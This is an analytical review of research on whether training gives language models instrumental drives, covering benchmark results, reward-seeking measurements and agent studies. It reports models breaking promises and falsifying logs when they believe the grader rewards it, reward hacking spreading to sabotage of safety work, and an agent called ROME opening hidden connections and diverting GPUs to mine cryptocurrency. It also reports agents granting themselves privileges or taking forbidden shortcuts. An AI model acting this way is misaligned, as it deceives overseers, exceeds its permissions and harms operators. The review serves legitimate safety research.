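Alparslan and colleagues compared 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose intermediate versions are published. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each version responded to the same 76 items from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025. The items cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

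| Stage | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 50 | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 450 | 27 | 35.5% |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| RLVR step 1375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early RLVR, followed by a decline, but most of the rise came before RLVR started. The number of instrumental responses rose by ten during DPO and by only six more at the peak, at step 200. At the other eight checkpoints up to step 450, the rate stayed between 34% and 41%, close to its level after DPO. RLVR seems to have made little difference for several hundred steps and then lowered the rate.

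The paper gives two sets of p-values for the fall from the first stage to the last: 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract, 0.009 and 0.02 in the body. The published counts allow a separate check. Thirteen items went from instrumental to not instrumental, and three went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$\frac{2\,(1 + 16 + 120 + 560)}{2^{16}} \approx 0.021$$

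So the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, whichever set is correct. For the larger OLMo-3-32B-Think, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. This result is less certain, because 17 items changed in one direction and 7 in the other (p = 0.064 on the same test). The researchers tested only the first and last stages of the larger model, so its rate could have peaked in between.

The individual rates are less reliable than the trend. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at step 200. Nearly half the responses at that step were counted as instrumental, so two judges labelling at random would agree about half the time. This makes the peak the least reliable number in the table. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often produce longer responses than that, and if the later copies exceeded the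 limit more often, the judges may have seen fewer finished plans from them.

A more basic limitation is that InstrumentalEval tests what a model writes about a story, not what it does. In one item, the model is organising a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks for its plans, including steps that humans might not notice straight away. A devious answer may just be role-play.

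*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured the effect of prompt wording by adding a short instruction to the end of each item. Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave instrumental responses to 82% of items when the instruction encouraged it to preserve its ability to act, and to 3% when the instruction forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behavior. A motive that a short instruction can switch off doesn't look much like a lasting drive, although a model could also hide a motive in response to such an instruction.

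The base version of the same model, which had only pretraining, scored 25% with the forbidding instruction and 60% with the other. Pretraining alone is enough to make a model write instrumental plans. The 25% may just reflect how poorly base models follow instructions.

He and colleagues built the benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Reinforcement learning eventually made OLMo-3 less likely to write about them. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking a maths answer gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. They also cite evidence that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, which could make instrumental responses rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them.

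### Reward as the shared element

Every task is graded, even if the tasks share no useful resource such as money. Reward itself is therefore the most obvious candidate for a general drive in these models, as LawrenceC suggested for any agent whose tasks become varied enough.

The behavioral selection model offers a way to compare reward-seeking with its rivals. It treats a motive as a pattern of computation that gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For a programming model, the chain of causes runs from its actions to the tests it passes, then to its reward, then to the motive's influence on the released model, and finally to what that model does in the world. Three kinds of motive can do equally well in training:

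- A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself.
- A *schemer* wants something that comes after release, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that its motive survives until then.
- A patchwork of context-bound habits wants nothing in general, but each habit produces the rewarded behaviour in its own setting.

The motive that developers intend can do worse than all three. Suppose a tenth of the programming tasks have a faulty test that only wrong code can pass. A model that simply wants to write correct code averages 0.9 per task, while a competent reward-seeker averages 1. In a simple version of the selection process, each motive's influence w grows at a rate proportional to the reward it brings. After T tasks, the ratio between the two is

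$$\frac{w_1(T)}{w_2(T)} = \frac{w_1(0)}{w_2(0)}\;e^{\eta\,\Delta\,T}$$

where Δ is the difference in average reward and η is the speed of learning. A reward-seeking motive that starts with a thousandth of the other's influence catches up when ηΔT reaches ln 1000, or about 6.9. Halving the number of faulty tests would double the training this takes. With no faulty tests, Δ is zero and the ratio never changes, so the outcome depends on whatever gave each motive its initial influence, including pretraining.

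Selection also continues after training, because developers test a model before they release it. They could openly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer would have a reason to refuse. Training may therefore produce reward-seekers that a careful developer would be likely to catch before release.

### A test for reward-seeking

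A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, describing an OpenAI grader that gives higher marks to code with a certain feature. A similar set described another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite. The features were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model trained on both sets, and a second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents showed a model acting on anyone's preference.

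Write R₁ for how often the first copy uses the feature, and R₂ for how often the second copy does. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four kinds of test.

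They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership or EU law as the run went on. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, the models' tendency to side with one over the other changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

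In one coding task that tests honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The researchers trained one copy of each checkpoint to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and another copy to believe the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
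|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was mostly honest when it believed honesty would earn reward, and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. A task about falsifying logs gave a similar result.

Pretraining can't explain the change, because both checkpoints had the same pretraining. Role-play is a less likely explanation here than for InstrumentalEval, because nothing in the prompt mentioned what the grader would reward. Later checkpoints might have recalled the documents better, but that should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on many tasks can strengthen a broad motive, although it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

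The motive passes the carry-over test convincingly. Habits from earlier tasks wouldn't make a model switch to single quotation marks on learning that a grader likes them. Persistence is harder to judge. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may think about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary chat. Researchers could test persistence by convincing a model that nobody will ever grade its work and then seeing whether it still does what a grader would like.

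Rewarding a model for cheating seems to strengthen its motive to do what the grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b with RLVR on programming tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. Before this training, the model's use of a coding feature differed by an average of 33 percentage points depending on what it believed the grader preferred. Afterwards, the difference was 86 points. The increase was much smaller in another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. The documents about the grader's preferences never mentioned altering tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than the trick that earned it reward.

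### How far cheating and good behaviour spread

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat in training, or *reward hack*, also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. According to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave the models factual information about reward hacks during pretraining, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments where cheating was possible. The other misbehavior began at about the same point in training as the cheating.

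A drive for reward doesn't obviously predict sabotage, which may earn no reward. The spread from cheating to sabotage fits better with a change of character. In the *persona selection model* of Sam Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. Training that rewards cheating would then favour a character who cheats, along with that character's other habits. On this account, the trait's breadth again comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning only selects it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that instructing the model during training to misbehave, a method called *inoculation*, reduced the spread. Presenting insecure code as course material had a similar effect in the fine-tuning experiments.

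Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They took an ordinary reinforcement learning mix and replaced 5% of it with realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and education. The reward in these conversations depended on fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the ordinary mix alone.

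The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently by other people or teams, and its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter version of the experiment, all of the added conversations were about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly.

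These gains came from the rewards rather than the conversations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations, but this explains only part of the effect. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered.

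The experiment's main weakness as evidence for the compression idea is that its graders already rewarded broad traits. It shows a broad trait carrying over to new tasks, not many narrow rewards merging into one trait. The result also fits the persona selection model, since pretraining text contains many honest and careful characters for training to select.

The researchers also tested whether role-play could override the trained behaviour. Prompting the models to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health questions from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34, a drop roughly half as large. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for careful medical advice, however. The trained behaviour evidently persists to some extent when the model is prompted to do the opposite.

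It also held up better under further training on bad medical advice. But the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so the advantage may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rewards for good traits.

### Gathering resources that no task requires

A model with a drive to gather resources should take more than its task needs. One possible case is an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that security monitoring during ROME's reinforcement learning led its developers to logs of the agent opening a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. They also found that it had diverted graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The developers describe such behaviour as spontaneous and unauthorised.

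This is closer to hoarding than anything in the benchmarks, but it wasn't a controlled test, and the logs alone can't show whether the agent would have mined coins it had no way to spend. The agent could also have learned the whole routine in pretraining, because the internet is full of accounts of intruders who mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in four incidents during security tests. By contrast, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that these models had pursued the assigned task recklessly and showed no goals beyond it.

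Controlled tests of finished models have found little unprompted resource-gathering. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for 2,800 tasks in total. The researchers counted actions that the task didn't need, such as hoarding resources, granting oneself extra privileges or hiding activity. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The judge was sensitive enough to flag every run in which the prompt told a model to seek power.

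Some of the confirmed cases may still have been mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, about 5.6%, partly because it invented instructions for later tasks and started on those tasks. Across all models, overreach was more common in tasks that took 16 to 20 steps (8.7%) than in those that took five or fewer (1.0%). A drive for power should also appear when the work is going well, so this pattern looks more like models trying anything that might help once they are stuck.

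*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closest to the persistence test. Its agents did office-style jobs with a shortcut available, such as taking cloud credits from another team or running a job on a more powerful account. Ten models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it.

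The researchers then varied the conditions one at a time, with 210 runs in each:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful, honest route open | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful, honest route blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are the language-model equivalent of opening and shutting the shops. With permission held constant, the models almost stopped using the shortcut once it no longer helped. If they had a drive for resources, at least some of them would have kept taking credits they didn't need. Raising the stakes made no difference, and in most of the confirmed cases the agent had tried the official route first, which also points to a strategy rather than a drive.

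These tests used only finished models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining and later training. Safety training may also have suppressed a drive that reinforcement learning had produced. The o3 checkpoints would be better subjects because they had no safety training and their reward-seeking grew over the training run. Giving them a permitted but useless shortcut would show whether a drive to acquire resources had also grown.
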